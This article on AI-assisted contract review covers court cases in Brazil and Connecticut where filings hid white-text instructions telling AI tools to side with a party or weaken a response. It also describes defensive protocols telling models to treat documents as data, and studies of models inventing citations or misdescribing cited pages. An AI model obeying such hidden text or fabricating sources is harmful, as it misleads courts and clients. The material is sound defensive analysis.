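Some hidden text will get past any check, so what the tool can do also matters. Nogacki advises giving it no powers beyond analysis. Murray found hidden instructions on web pages for software to delete data or send it to an outside address. A review tool that can't send email, change the playbook or approve a contract can't do that kind of damage, and the worst result of a missed command is a misleading memo. That memo can still cost the customer 370,000, but a lawyer has a chance to catch the error.

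### The Parauapebas case

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, decided a claim for R$842,500.87 by a worker who said his employer had never registered his employment. The employer filed no defence and didn't attend the hearing. The worker's opening petition contained white text on a white background, addressed to AI systems and meant to make them produce a weak response to the petition. The court concluded that the text was aimed at any AI system used by the other party or by the court itself.

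Accounts differ on how the text was discovered. The court uses Galileu, a generative AI tool for Brazil's labour courts. Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, writes that Galileu identified the text, and cites a G1 news report that the tool raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, writes that a court clerk revealed the text by changing the font colour. Sagin writes that the court noticed formal anomalies in the petition, and doubts that court tools in Brazil generally filter out hidden text by themselves.

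These accounts are compatible if the tool flagged the problem and a person then confirmed it. Even then, Galileu caught a blunt order that no honest petition would contain. That doesn't show that a company's own tool would detect a hidden sentence praising the liability cap.

The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior, held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document, even though the text had achieved nothing because the employer never filed a defence for it to weaken. He penalised the two lawyers who had signed the petition but not the worker they represented, because drafting is a lawyer's job and the worker had neither the technical knowledge nor access to the drafting. Brazilian law normally leaves it to the bar to discipline lawyers. According to Sagin, the judge reasoned that this rule protects lawyers' independence in representing a client, which does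 not include sabotaging the court's systems.

The fine was 10% of the value of the claim, half the legal maximum, and came to about R$84,250 ($16,000). The judge also reported the lawyers to the bar and to the regional labour court's disciplinary office. Their client still won part of his claim.

Other Brazilian judges have since dealt with similar conduct. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that in June an appeal judge in the state of Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 against a lawyer. Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that in October Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000.

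### The Milford case

The American case, *Elliot v. New York Bariatric Group*, came before the Connecticut Superior Court in Milford. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had sued over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In July 2026 he filed documents containing instructions, in white 3-point type, for any AI system to take his side and treat a clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake.

People at the court found the hidden text without AI. According to a court order quoted in Koebler (2026), *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, two of the plaintiff's filings seemed to have extra "white space" compared with his others. This was partly luck, since a more careful author could have hidden the text without leaving a gap. The court ordered the plaintiff to explain himself, and he responded by hiding further messages in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing.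 Judge Walter Spader Jr. didn't believe his explanation that the first text was an audit of whether the court read his filings and that the later ones were a joke.

*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of 6 August at length. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any ruling, but Spader held that "the wrong lies in the attempt". Connecticut's recently adopted AI rules require people to verify an AI tool's output but don't mention tampering with its input, so Spader relied on the older duty of candour to the court and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which is improper because the other side can't see or answer it. He also treated the concealment as evidence of a bad purpose, since the plaintiff could have addressed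 AI systems openly.

Spader withdrew electronic filing permission from the plaintiff, who must now file on paper. The plaintiff can continue his case, and Spader described the penalty as the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct. Paper filing also cleans the document very effectively, because white text disappears when printed. Nogacki calls this the second ruling of its kind in the world, but the fines in Paraíba came before it.

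Neither ruling gives a company much protection in a negotiation. Both rest on duties that people owe to a court, which are stricter than those two businesses owe each other when discussing a supply contract. Spader's reasoning also permits the supplier's second draft, because everybody can see the sentence about market practice. Nogacki replies that visible text is a safeguard only when somebody reads it, and experienced lawyers tend to skip phrases like "generally accepted practice" because every drafter uses them.

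### Comparing the contract with its operative text

For visible cues, Nogacki proposes that a lawyer prepare a second version of the contract containing only the operative text. The lawyer keeps definitions, rights, obligations, caps and deadlines, and removes phrases about consensus, statements about the circumstances of the deal, references to authority and the recitals, which are the opening paragraphs that explain the background to a contract. The tool reviews both versions, and the lawyer looks more closely if the ratings differ.

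The supplier's clause might read: "In line with accepted market practice and Restatement (Second) of Contracts section 205, the parties, as sophisticated businesses dealing at arm's length, agree that the Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the fees paid in the three months before the claim." The lawyer would keep only the words from "the Supplier's total liability" onwards.

Suppose the customer has no playbook, and the tool rates the full clause and the operative text five times each. The full clause gets four greens and a yellow, and the operative text gets four reds and a yellow. A gap that wide is unlikely to be noise, so the extra words probably changed the rating. The lawyer then reads the clause, calculates the 30,000 limit and decides whether the customer can accept it.

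Nogacki calls the difference a signal rather than proof, because the lawyer may have removed something material, such as the statement about sophisticated parties. He therefore wants a lawyer, not software, to prepare the operative version.

Matching ratings are harder to interpret. If the tool rates both versions green, the decorative wording made no visible difference, but the cap may still be bad for the customer. Without a playbook, the model might consider a three-month cap normal even when the clause states it plainly. Cleaning the document does not correct that kind of poor judgment. If a playbook sets a fallback of six months, the tool should rate both versions red, and the comparison adds little.

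The main practical problem is the lawyer's time. Somebody has to read the whole contract to strip it, and AI review was supposed to avoid that. At three minutes a clause, 40 clauses would take two hours, and the lawyer in the example has one hour. It makes more sense to strip only some of the clauses. Nogacki also suggests that people read the clauses the model rated best and those that are longer than necessary, which helps in choosing what to strip. A company could start with green clauses for which the playbook gives no number.

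Nogacki wants the two sides to share the work by agreeing on an operative version, both running their tools on it, and signing the full version. He adds that a party that refuses to supply an operative version "has said something about its contract". This seems too harsh, because an honest supplier might refuse on the grounds that a second text costs money to prepare or that the parties could later dispute which text shows what they meant.

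### Letting software do the cleaning

A company could save the lawyer's time by having a second model do the cleaning, in one of two ways. The second model can rewrite each clause in neutral language, or it can extract the facts into a form with fixed fields. In both cases, the model that assigns the rating never receives the supplier's prose. For the liability cap, it might receive the following:

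| Method | What the rating model receives |
|---|---|
| Lawyer's operative text | "The Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the fees paid in the three months before the claim." |
| Neutral rewrite | "The Supplier has to pay at most three months' fees." |
| Fixed fields | Cap: yes. Basis: fees paid. Period: three months before the claim. Exceptions: none found. |

The neutral rewrite sounds right but omits the word "paid", so a reader would think the limit is 30,000 even when it is lower. Even a careful rewriter will make some mistakes of this kind. If each clause independently has a 2% chance of changing meaning, a contract with 40 clauses has a 55% chance of containing at least one such change (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

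The rewriting model also has to read the original, so the cues can mislead it too. It might write that the supplier's liability is subject to "a standard cap of three months' fees". The supplier's opinion would then reach the rating model in a supposedly neutral summary, with no sign that it came from the supplier. This could be worse than showing the rating model the original clause, where the claim at least appears in the supplier's draft. The company can reduce the risk by banning adjectives such as "standard", "reasonable" and "balanced" from the rewrite unless they are part of an obligation, as in "reasonable efforts". Ordinary software can search for the banned words.

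The little evidence on rewriting as a defence comes from a very different kind of attack. Nogacki cites a study by Xiaogeng Liu and co-authors, who attacked an old Llama 2 model with strings of gibberish and tried five defences, including paraphrasing the text before analysis. The defences cut the effectiveness of one type of attack by 32%, but an adapted version regained 85% of its original strength. Paraphrasing might well do less against a persuasive sentence. It disrupts gibberish, which depends on its exact characters, but a faithful paraphrase will repeat a claim about market practice.

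Fixed fields are stricter, since a "period" field that accepts only a number of months cannot contain the supplier's reassurance. The extracting model can still enter the wrong number, but software or a lawyer can check a number against the clause much more easily than they can judge whether a paraphrase is fair. When the playbook sets a limit, software can also assign the rating directly from the form.

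*O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note from CIJMG, a research centre of the Minas Gerais state courts in Brazil, recommends filters that remove metadata, hidden text and suspicious formatting before an AI tool processes a filing. It also advises court staff to use AI for summaries, extraction and structured research, and never to let it weigh evidence or decide the merits, on the grounds that a narrow task gives hidden commands less to influence.

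However, the form's fields should record what a clause does without evaluating it. If a field covers whether the cap is in line with the market, the extracting model may copy the answer from the supplier's own sentence, and the rating model will then receive the supplier's promotional claim as fact.

The form also misses any term its designers didn't expect. Suppose the supplier's draft lets the supplier lower the cap if the customer pays an invoice late. A form with fields for the basis, period and exceptions has no place for this, so the rating model would receive an ordinary cap. An "other terms" free-text field would solve that problem but let the supplier's prose back in. A safer approach would be for the extracting model to mark any sentence that doesn't fit the form and send it to a lawyer in its original wording. Terms like "reasonable efforts" will often go to the lawyer for the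 same reason.

Extraction looks clearly better than rewriting for clauses built around a number, because its errors are easier to find. Rewriting can cover a wider range of clauses, but it requires trusting the rewriter. Rewriting probably works best as a second opinion, with a lawyer reading the original whenever its rating differs from that of the rewritten version.

No one appears to have tested the lawyer's operative text, neutral rewriting or fixed fields as a defence in contract review. Yadav and Gurugubelli found errors when models extracted terms from ordinary contracts, which is a reason for some caution about these methods. A proper test would plant cues in contracts, run each cleaning method, and count the cues that remain and the operative terms that are lost.

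### Why a warning to the model is a weak substitute

An alternative to cleaning the document is to tell the model not to trust it, as courts in Brazil are doing. CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026), from a similar centre in the state of Acre, adopts a protocol of eleven guidelines that users paste in at the start of every session with an AI tool. Under the protocol, the model must follow only the user's own commands and treat all the case material as inert data. It must also look for signs of manipulation, such as hidden orders, false claims of authority and invisible characters, and warn the user if it finds any. In serious cases, it must withhold its draft until the user confirms.

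Telling a model to ignore instructions in the document takes almost no effort and may stop some crude attacks. But according to Kancelaria Skarbiec, the warning gave little protection when the team behind *Publish to Perish* (2025), a study of AI peer review, tried it in 2026.

Warnings of this kind leave a gap for contracts. The sentence "This limit reflects accepted market practice" makes a factual claim and gives no instruction, so a model could obey the warning and still give the sentence weight. Calling the contract inert data doesn't help much either, since the model is supposed to base its rating on that data.

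A broader warning to disregard any claim about market practice would lead the AI to ignore true claims too. Brown and colleagues found a similar problem when their warning to a judge model prevented some useful corrections.

Cleaning has the same drawback, but the company can see what it has removed. A lawyer can compare the two versions, notice the claim about market practice and ask the supplier for evidence. With a warning, the sentence stays in the model's input, and nobody can tell how much it affected the model's output.

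### A contract term against content addressed to machines

Nogacki also proposes a contract term in which the parties say whether they use AI tools to analyse documents, agree to treat each other's documents as untrusted input, and promise not to include content addressed to automated systems. Such terms are rare today, but he expects them to become standard.

The promise would fill part of the gap left by the court rulings by creating a duty between the parties when no court is involved. It would also make motive irrelevant. The Milford plaintiff claimed to be testing the court, and a company might also hide a harmless marker in a draft to find out whether the other side reads it with AI. Nogacki advises firmly against such markers, and the promise would ban them.

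Without the term, a deceived customer would have to rely on general law. Nogacki argues that existing rules on fraud could apply, since deceiving a person's interpreter also deceives that person. He acknowledges that nobody has yet applied the rules he discusses to a manipulated tool.

To prevent manipulation, the term has to bind the supplier before the customer's tool reviews the drafts, so a promise that appears only in the final contract comes too late. The parties could put the term in the confidentiality agreement they sign before negotiations begin. Alternatively, the final contract could state that none of the earlier drafts contained such content, which would give the customer a claim if the statement was false.

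The ban also needs careful wording, because many harmless files contain content for machines, such as picture descriptions for blind readers' software or codes that let a company's system fill in names and dates. A ban on text that affects an AI review but isn't visible to a person looking at the page, with exceptions for these uses, would be easier to apply than a ban on all content for machines. The parties could settle most disputes about it by opening the file.

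However, a ban on hidden text wouldn't cover the supplier's sentence about market practice. Nogacki's wider ban on content addressed to machines probably wouldn't either, because the supplier can always say it wrote the sentence for human readers.

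## The case for checking every cited authority at its source

One defence is to delete the Restatement reference so that it doesn't reach the rating model, but then nobody finds out that section 205 doesn't support the cap. Another is to check the reference by reading section 205.

A citation is a claim about a document, so anyone who can open the document can test the claim. Reading section 205 of the Restatement settles whether it deals with liability caps, though people can still reasonably disagree about whether three months' fees is a fair cap. The supplier also can't influence the answer, because it didn't write the Restatement. Quotation checks, reworded clauses and cleaned copies all start from text that the supplier wrote.

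Courts require anyone who relies on a source to open it. Reed Smith's *Attorney Sanctions Failures in AI and Electronic Document Management* quotes a federal court that in 2025 called the duty to ensure a cited case is good law "nearly as old as the practice of law". A federal judge in Connecticut told lawyers to "read the cases" that appear in AI output, according to Law360's *Atty Faces Sanctions Over Fake Quotes In Taco TM Fight*. The lawyer facing sanctions in that dispute said in a declaration, quoted in Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, that every quotation must be exact, every paraphrase must be faithful and every pinpoint citation must give the correct page or paragraph.

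### Where authorities enter a contract review

Some authorities are cited in the contract itself, like section 205 in the supplier's second draft. Others come up during the negotiation. For example, if the customer asks for a higher cap, the supplier's lawyer might reply in a margin comment that courts routinely enforce caps of three months' fees, and name a case.

The AI's own memo may also cite authorities that don't exist. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models 92 requests for court documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations in the results. The early models invented or misnamed about 25% of the cases. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. A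 current tool connected to a legal database probably invents fewer cases.

Anthropic's review instructions prioritise checking these recalled citations, but not the supplier's. A full check has to cover both, because fake references can sway models and the supplier has an interest in the outcome.

### Six questions about section 205

Looking up a citation in a database shows only that the source exists. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a trademark case in which a lawyer's filings contained 13 fake citations, as well as fictitious quotations attributed to eight real cases, all of which would have passed a lookup.

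In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose a stricter standard called legal warrant. An authority warrants a claim only if it exists, is current, applies in the relevant jurisdiction, has the legal status the writer gives it and supports the claim. In their example, someone who lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The relevant rule sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cited the 30-day deadline would be wrong even though its source is genuine and relevant.

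A contract reviewer can turn this standard into five questions about the source and add one about the contract. For the supplier's cap, the answers are as follows:

1. **Does the source exist?** Yes. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts has a section 205.
2. **Is it in force?** For a statute, the reviewer would look for a repeal or an amendment, and for a case, a later decision that overruled it. The Restatement never had the force of law, so the reviewer should check whether courts still follow the section.
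3. **Does it apply in this jurisdiction?** That depends on the law that governs the contract, which another clause usually specifies. An American summary carries little weight if the contract is under English law. If it is under the law of an American state, the question is whether that state's courts have accepted the section.
4. **What does the pinpoint contain?** Section 205 is about good faith in performing and enforcing a contract.
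5. **Does that support the statement?** No. A duty of good faith doesn't show that a cap of three months' fees is normal or fair.
6. **Would the clause's effect change without it?** No. The supplier would still pay at most 30,000.

Section 205 is therefore an unsupported citation, a real authority that does not support the statement attached to it. If anything, its duty to enforce the contract in good faith might help a customer who argues that the supplier is abusing the cap.

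The question about the clause's effect matters because some references change what the clause requires. If a clause requires the supplier to handle personal data "in accordance with Article 28 of the GDPR", the European data protection law, deleting the reference removes the duties it brings in. The reference is part of the operative text, and the reviewer has to read Article 28 to find out what the supplier has promised.

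A citation can also pass every test and still weaken the customer's position. Suppose the supplier cites a real and recent decision, from the right court, that enforced a cap of three months' fees between two businesses. That decision makes a court more likely to hold the customer to the cap and leave it with the loss of 370,000, so a tool would be wrong to treat the clause as safer because it is well supported. Checking the citation establishes whether it is reliable, but the customer still needs to calculate its possible loss to judge the risk.

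### Claims with no source to open

The phrase "accepted market practice" names no source, so there is nothing to look up. This gap is serious because Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the phrase persuades a model more than the Restatement reference does.

The customer can ask the supplier what the claim is based on. If the supplier sends an industry survey, the reviewer can check whether it exists, how old it is, which countries and kinds of contract it covers, and whether it found that caps of three months' fees are common. If the supplier has nothing to send, the customer knows to give the phrase no weight.

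Checking a citation also doesn't undo its influence on the tool. The model may have rated the clause green before the lawyer looks up the cited section, and a lawyer who reads only the red clauses won't look it up at all. So the tool should list every authority cited in the contract, whatever the clause's rating, and rate a clause again without any reference that fails the check.

### Recognising a wrong page

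*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether models can do this checking. It used about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to courts. Each citation was offered as direct support for a legal statement. Verma left some unchanged and altered others, either by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number within the right case. The models received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no specific page, and had to decide whether the source supported the statement.

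Fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each flagged between 93% and 100% of the faulty citations that pointed to an unrelated case. When the wrong case was one cited nearby in the same opinion, they flagged between 74% and 93%. When only the page was wrong, they flagged between 37% and 61% of the errors in opinions and between 52% and 83% of those in briefs.

The false positive rate, the share of sound citations that a checker flags wrongly, matters just as much. Verma tried to improve the results with page-grounded instructions. These told the model to look for any quoted words on the page itself and not to accept a citation merely because the topic matched. For court opinions, the percentages for five of the configurations were:

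| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, page-grounded | Sound citations flagged, page-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3 | 7.7 | 62.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |

Verma concludes that the instructions made models more likely to flag any citation, but no more selective. That fits GPT-4o, which flagged half of the sound citations. It seems too harsh for Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions while its false positive rate rose by one point. In briefs, the share of wrong pages it caught rose from 54.0% to 77.3%, and its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.1%.

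The best model depends on how much time the lawyer has. If five of 100 citations to court opinions gave the wrong page, Opus 4.6 with the page-grounded instructions would catch two or three of the five and wrongly flag about five correct citations. GPT-5.4 would catch about four and wrongly flag 18 or 19.

GPT-5 confidently misdescribed the cited text in about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. For example, one brief quoted a decision about a casino company for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context", and Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page contained a sentence that isn't there. A tool should show the lawyer the cited passage next to the statement, because the model may invent its description of the passage.

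Ordinary software could catch many of these errors. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the citation included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A text search that allowed for formatting differences would have found that. It can't help when the writer paraphrases the source, as the supplier does with section 205.

Some of the apparent misses may not be mistakes. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time, and a neighbouring page sometimes supports the statement too. The models are also at least a generation old. Still, wrong pages are a fair stand-in for section 205, since in both cases the source is real and in the right general area but doesn't support the statement. Section 205 might be easier to check, because it is much shorter than a page of a court opinion.

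### Finding the source as well as reading it

In practice, the tool also has to find the source. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built a dataset of 1,300 excerpts to test this. They took 1,000 from appellate briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were models' statements of what a case had decided, which the researchers checked by hand. They ran the tests on 390 of the excerpts. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, and take up to 30 steps per excerpt.

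With these tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without them. But only 40.8% of its flags were correct, so its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, was 55.0%. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, had the best F1 score, 68.8%. Its flags were correct 76.1% of the time, but it found only 62.8% of the errors.

Suppose a lawyer runs both systems on a stack of documents with 50 faulty citations, and checking each flag takes ten minutes. At the rates in the study, the workload would be:

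| System | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | Time to check all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42 | 8 | 61 | 17 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 19 | 10 | 7 hours |

With GPT-5, the lawyer would spend about ten of the 17 hours on citations that have nothing wrong with them. That may be worthwhile if a missed error could be very expensive, but a lawyer who finds that most flags are false may stop taking them seriously.

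A larger share of flags would probably be false in ordinary work, where faulty citations are likely to be rarer than the one in four or so in the dataset. If five in 100 citations were faulty, and each system kept raising false alarms at the same rate per sound citation, about nine in ten of GPT-5's flags and about two in three of Opus 4.8's would be false. These estimates are rough because one citation can produce several flags.

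Detection rates also varied widely by type of error, which the totals don't show. GPT-5 found every non-existent case and every mismatched case name, 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong pinpoints. Opus 4.8 found 66.4% of misstated holdings and almost none of the wrong pinpoints. The supplier's use of section 205 is closest to a misstated holding, so the results for that category are the most relevant here.

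Liu and colleagues attribute the poor pinpoint results to missing page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. This is probably only part of the explanation, because when Verma gave GPT-5 the cited page, it still missed 23% of the wrong pages in briefs and 44.5% in opinions. Better databases would help, but models would still sometimes misjudge what a page supports.

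The checks were still useful. While investigating false alarms, Liu and colleagues discovered that GPT-5 had caught more than ten real citation mistakes by lawyers in the original briefs.

Both studies used only American case law, not contracts. Contracts are more likely to refer to statutes, regulations and technical standards, and Verma deliberately left statutes out. The results are good evidence that a model shouldn't make the final decision on whether a source supports a statement, but they don't give an error rate for contract review.

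### From Mata v. Avianca to the 2026 rulings

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Liu and colleagues have since counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the total is still growing, although many people expected the problem to fade as models improved and lawyers learned from the penalties.

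Using a specialised legal research tool does not excuse a lawyer from checking citations. In *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut sanctioned a lawyer whose fabricated citations came from such a tool.

The most useful ruling for contract reviewers came from the Connecticut Supreme Court in August 2026. The appeal was about whether Hartford's fair rent commission could order a landlord to drop an eviction case, according to the court's notice in *TOV Realty, LLC v. Angel Suarez et al* (2025). The landlord's lawyer told the court that he had done his own research and checked his citations, then pasted his drafts into ChatGPT to improve them. ChatGPT added new citations and changed existing ones without his knowledge, InternetUA reports in *ChatGPT вигадав судові рішення, а адвокат подав їх до суду* (2026). Yale law students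 on the other side found the invented cases.

The court attributed the seven errors to negligence, according to Law360's *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs*. It ordered the lawyer to take six hours of further training, and both him and his firm to donate $1,000 to an organisation that teaches lawyers about generative AI. As his account shows, a company's lawyer who verifies the authorities in a review memo and then has the AI shorten it has to verify them again.

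In June 2026, Connecticut's trial courts adopted a rule that anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a court document "shall independently verify all citations, legal authorities or evidence produced by generative AI" (Connecticut Practice Book, section 4-9, quoted in Mealey's). Anyone who fails to do so can lose the case as a penalty. A signature on a filing now certifies compliance, and the court has no duty to check. New York adopted a similar rule the same month. According to LexBlog, it allows lawyers to use AI without disclosing it but requires them to verify the result.

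In July 2026, the Supreme Court of India set aside an insolvency tribunal's decision that had relied on invented precedents, along with the appeal decision that had upheld it (*Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*, 2026). The Court held that reliance on fake precedents makes a decision void, according to SCC Online's *Supreme Court* (2026). Free Press Journal reports in *Supreme Court Pulls Up NCLT Over AI Generated Fake Judgments* that this applies even if the fake precedents influenced the decision only in part, and that lawyers who cite them commit professional misconduct.

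Penalties for lawyers are getting heavier too. On 24 November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases and committed other violations, as Court News Ohio reports in *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

The contract customer has to check the citation before signing, because it can't count on a remedy like India's. Although a bad citation can void a judgment, it will normally leave a liability cap in force. A customer that reads section 205 only after the loss will still recover just 30,000, unless it can show that the supplier deceived it.

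These court rules also don't apply to a contract review, because nobody files the contract or the memo in court. Even in court, Connecticut's rule would not cover a citation that the supplier's lawyer wrote without AI. But the principle behind the rules may be spreading. Verma points to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal in which the court refused to compensate one side for the other lawyer's fabricated citations, partly because that side hadn't reported them. This suggests lawyers may have to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. California's bar has also proposed that lawyers verify any technology-generated output they use for a client, which would include an AI memo about a contract, according to Particle.news' *California and Connecticut Push New AI Verification Rules*.

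### Cost and unequal access

The obvious objection is that checking every authority takes too long. If a contract refers to six authorities and each takes 15 minutes to check, a lawyer who has an hour for the whole contract would need an hour and a half for the authorities alone. Contracts do tend to contain far fewer citations than briefs. The longest brief in Liu and colleagues' collection had more than 1,000 citations.

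The lawyer can save most of this time by asking the last of the six questions first. If the cap works the same way without section 205, the lawyer can ignore the reference and have the tool rate the clause without it. Only a reference that changes the clause's effect needs the full check. For the AI's memo and the supplier's comments, the lawyer can ask whether the customer's decision would change without the authority. If the memo advises the customer to accept the cap because a court would refuse to enforce it, somebody has to read the case.

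A lawyer who takes this shortcut won't learn whether the supplier's citations are reliable. A plainly wrong citation would be a good reason to read the rest of the draft more carefully, so a company could check one or two decorative references in each contract.

Unequal access is harder to fix. American court opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. CourtListener is free, but it had no match for about a tenth of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from briefs. It also doesn't show whether a case is still good law. For that, a lawyer needs a citator, which tracks where later courts have followed, criticised or overruled a decision. Bar and Bench's *Why Fake Cititations are becoming the Biggest Trust Problem in Legal AI* argues that legal AI is unreliable without a citator,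 but the article promotes a company that sells one.

Poor access affects AI tools too. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Opus 4.8 flagged about 11%. A small business that relies on free sources may therefore get more false alarms than a large company and have fewer ways to resolve them. A tool should report "not found in this database" separately from "does not exist".

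The problem is avoidable. Canada has a free public database, CanLII, with judgments from all its courts and generally complete coverage since 2001. Liu and colleagues note that a Canadian tribunal could reasonably expect people to confirm that a case exists with "a simple search on CanLII". They also recommend broader free access in the United States.

In a negotiation, the customer can also ask the supplier for a copy of the page it cites. A supplier that has read the authority can send the page in minutes. If the supplier can't, the customer can ask it to delete the reference, and the supplier loses nothing by agreeing if the clause works the same without it.

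## Whether wording can be changed without changing legal effect

A supplier can safely delete the Restatement reference only if the clause has the same legal effect without it. Paraphrase tests and document cleaning assume that none of their changes or deletions alters legal effect. If a supposedly harmless rewording does change the deal, a tool is right to change its rating, and a cleaning step that introduces the rewording leaves the customer with a review of the wrong contract.

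Critics of these two defences argue that contract law doesn't separate style from substance, because judges attach consequences to particular phrases, introductory paragraphs and even type size. Their examples are good, but most fall into a few kinds of wording that a lawyer can list in advance.

### Phrases with a settled legal meaning

A term of art is a phrase with a specific legal meaning, which may differ from its everyday one. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Quebec. Most people use "automobile" and "vehicle" interchangeably, but in Quebec law an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle can also move by human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile, and a model that swapped the two words in an insurance contract could add or remove cover for cyclists.

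The phrase "consequential loss" is a more common source of error in commercial contracts. In *Croudace v Cawoods* (1978), the English Court of Appeal held that a clause excluding consequential loss did not exclude losses that follow directly and naturally from the breach. If a rewriting model changed the phrase to "any losses that result from the breach", the customer would seem to have given up its claim to those direct losses as well.

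Lawyers disagree about whether some phrases differ in legal effect. Contracts use "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts" when a party promises to try, not to succeed. An American Bar Association committee ranks five such standards, with "best efforts" at the top. But most American courts, including those of New York and Delaware, see no difference between "best" and "reasonable" efforts, according to *Is This Really the Best We Can Do?* (Thau, 2021). In *Menn v. ConMed Corporation* (2022), a Delaware Court of Chancery judge noted that the court had consistently treated "best efforts" as on a par with "commercially reasonable efforts" (quoted in Weil's *The Supposed Hierarchy of Efforts Clauses*).

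English law probably distinguishes "reasonable endeavours" from "best endeavours". Flaux (2007), in *Rhodia International Holdings Ltd. Rhodia UK Ltd. v Huntsman International Llc*, reasoned that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires a party to take one reasonable course, while "best endeavours" probably requires it to take every reasonable course. Adams Drafting's *English Case on "Best Endeavours" and "Reasonable Endeavours"* describes this as dictum, a remark that wasn't necessary to the decision. Flaux also equated "all reasonable endeavours" with "best endeavours", but a later English judge rejected that, according to SCL's *A Variety of Endeavours*.

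Replacing "best" with "reasonable" in an efforts clause may weaken the supplier's duty under English law but change nothing in the same contract under New York law. Anyone who labels this edit as harmless or material therefore has to name the governing law. These clauses can involve very large sums. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in January 2026, the sellers of a robotics company stood to receive up to $2.35 billion more if the buyer used "commercially reasonable efforts" to develop the company's devices, according to Justice LeGrow's opinion.

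### Recitals, bold type and statements about the parties

Nogacki's operative version of a contract leaves out the recitals, but English courts have used recitals to interpret contracts since at least the nineteenth century. In *Ex parte Dawes* (1886), Lord Esher held that clear recitals govern the interpretation when the operative part is ambiguous, but that a clear operative part prevails over them.

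Suppose the customer buys two services, and the cap refers to "the fees paid in the three months before the claim". If one service fails, "the fees" could mean those for both services or only for the one that failed. A recital stating that the parties agreed a single price for a single package would support the higher figure. A tool that received only the operative text could not take that recital into account.

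Layout can have legal effect too. In most sales by merchants, American law adds a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, known as the implied warranty of merchantability. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller who disclaims this warranty by name in a written contract must do so conspicuously. Section 1-201 defines a conspicuous term as one presented so that a reasonable person ought to have noticed it. The same disclaimer may therefore be valid in large bold type but not in small print. A tool that receives only plain text can't detect the difference, and might report that a buyer has no warranty when the buyer does.

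Statements about the parties' sophistication can affect whether a liability cap is enforceable. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier that deals on its own standard terms can generally rely on a cap only if it is reasonable. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's cap, partly because experienced businesses of equal bargaining power are usually the best judges of whether their terms are fair. The court looked at the companies' actual circumstances, so describing a small business as sophisticated doesn't make it so, though the supplier can still cite the description in court.

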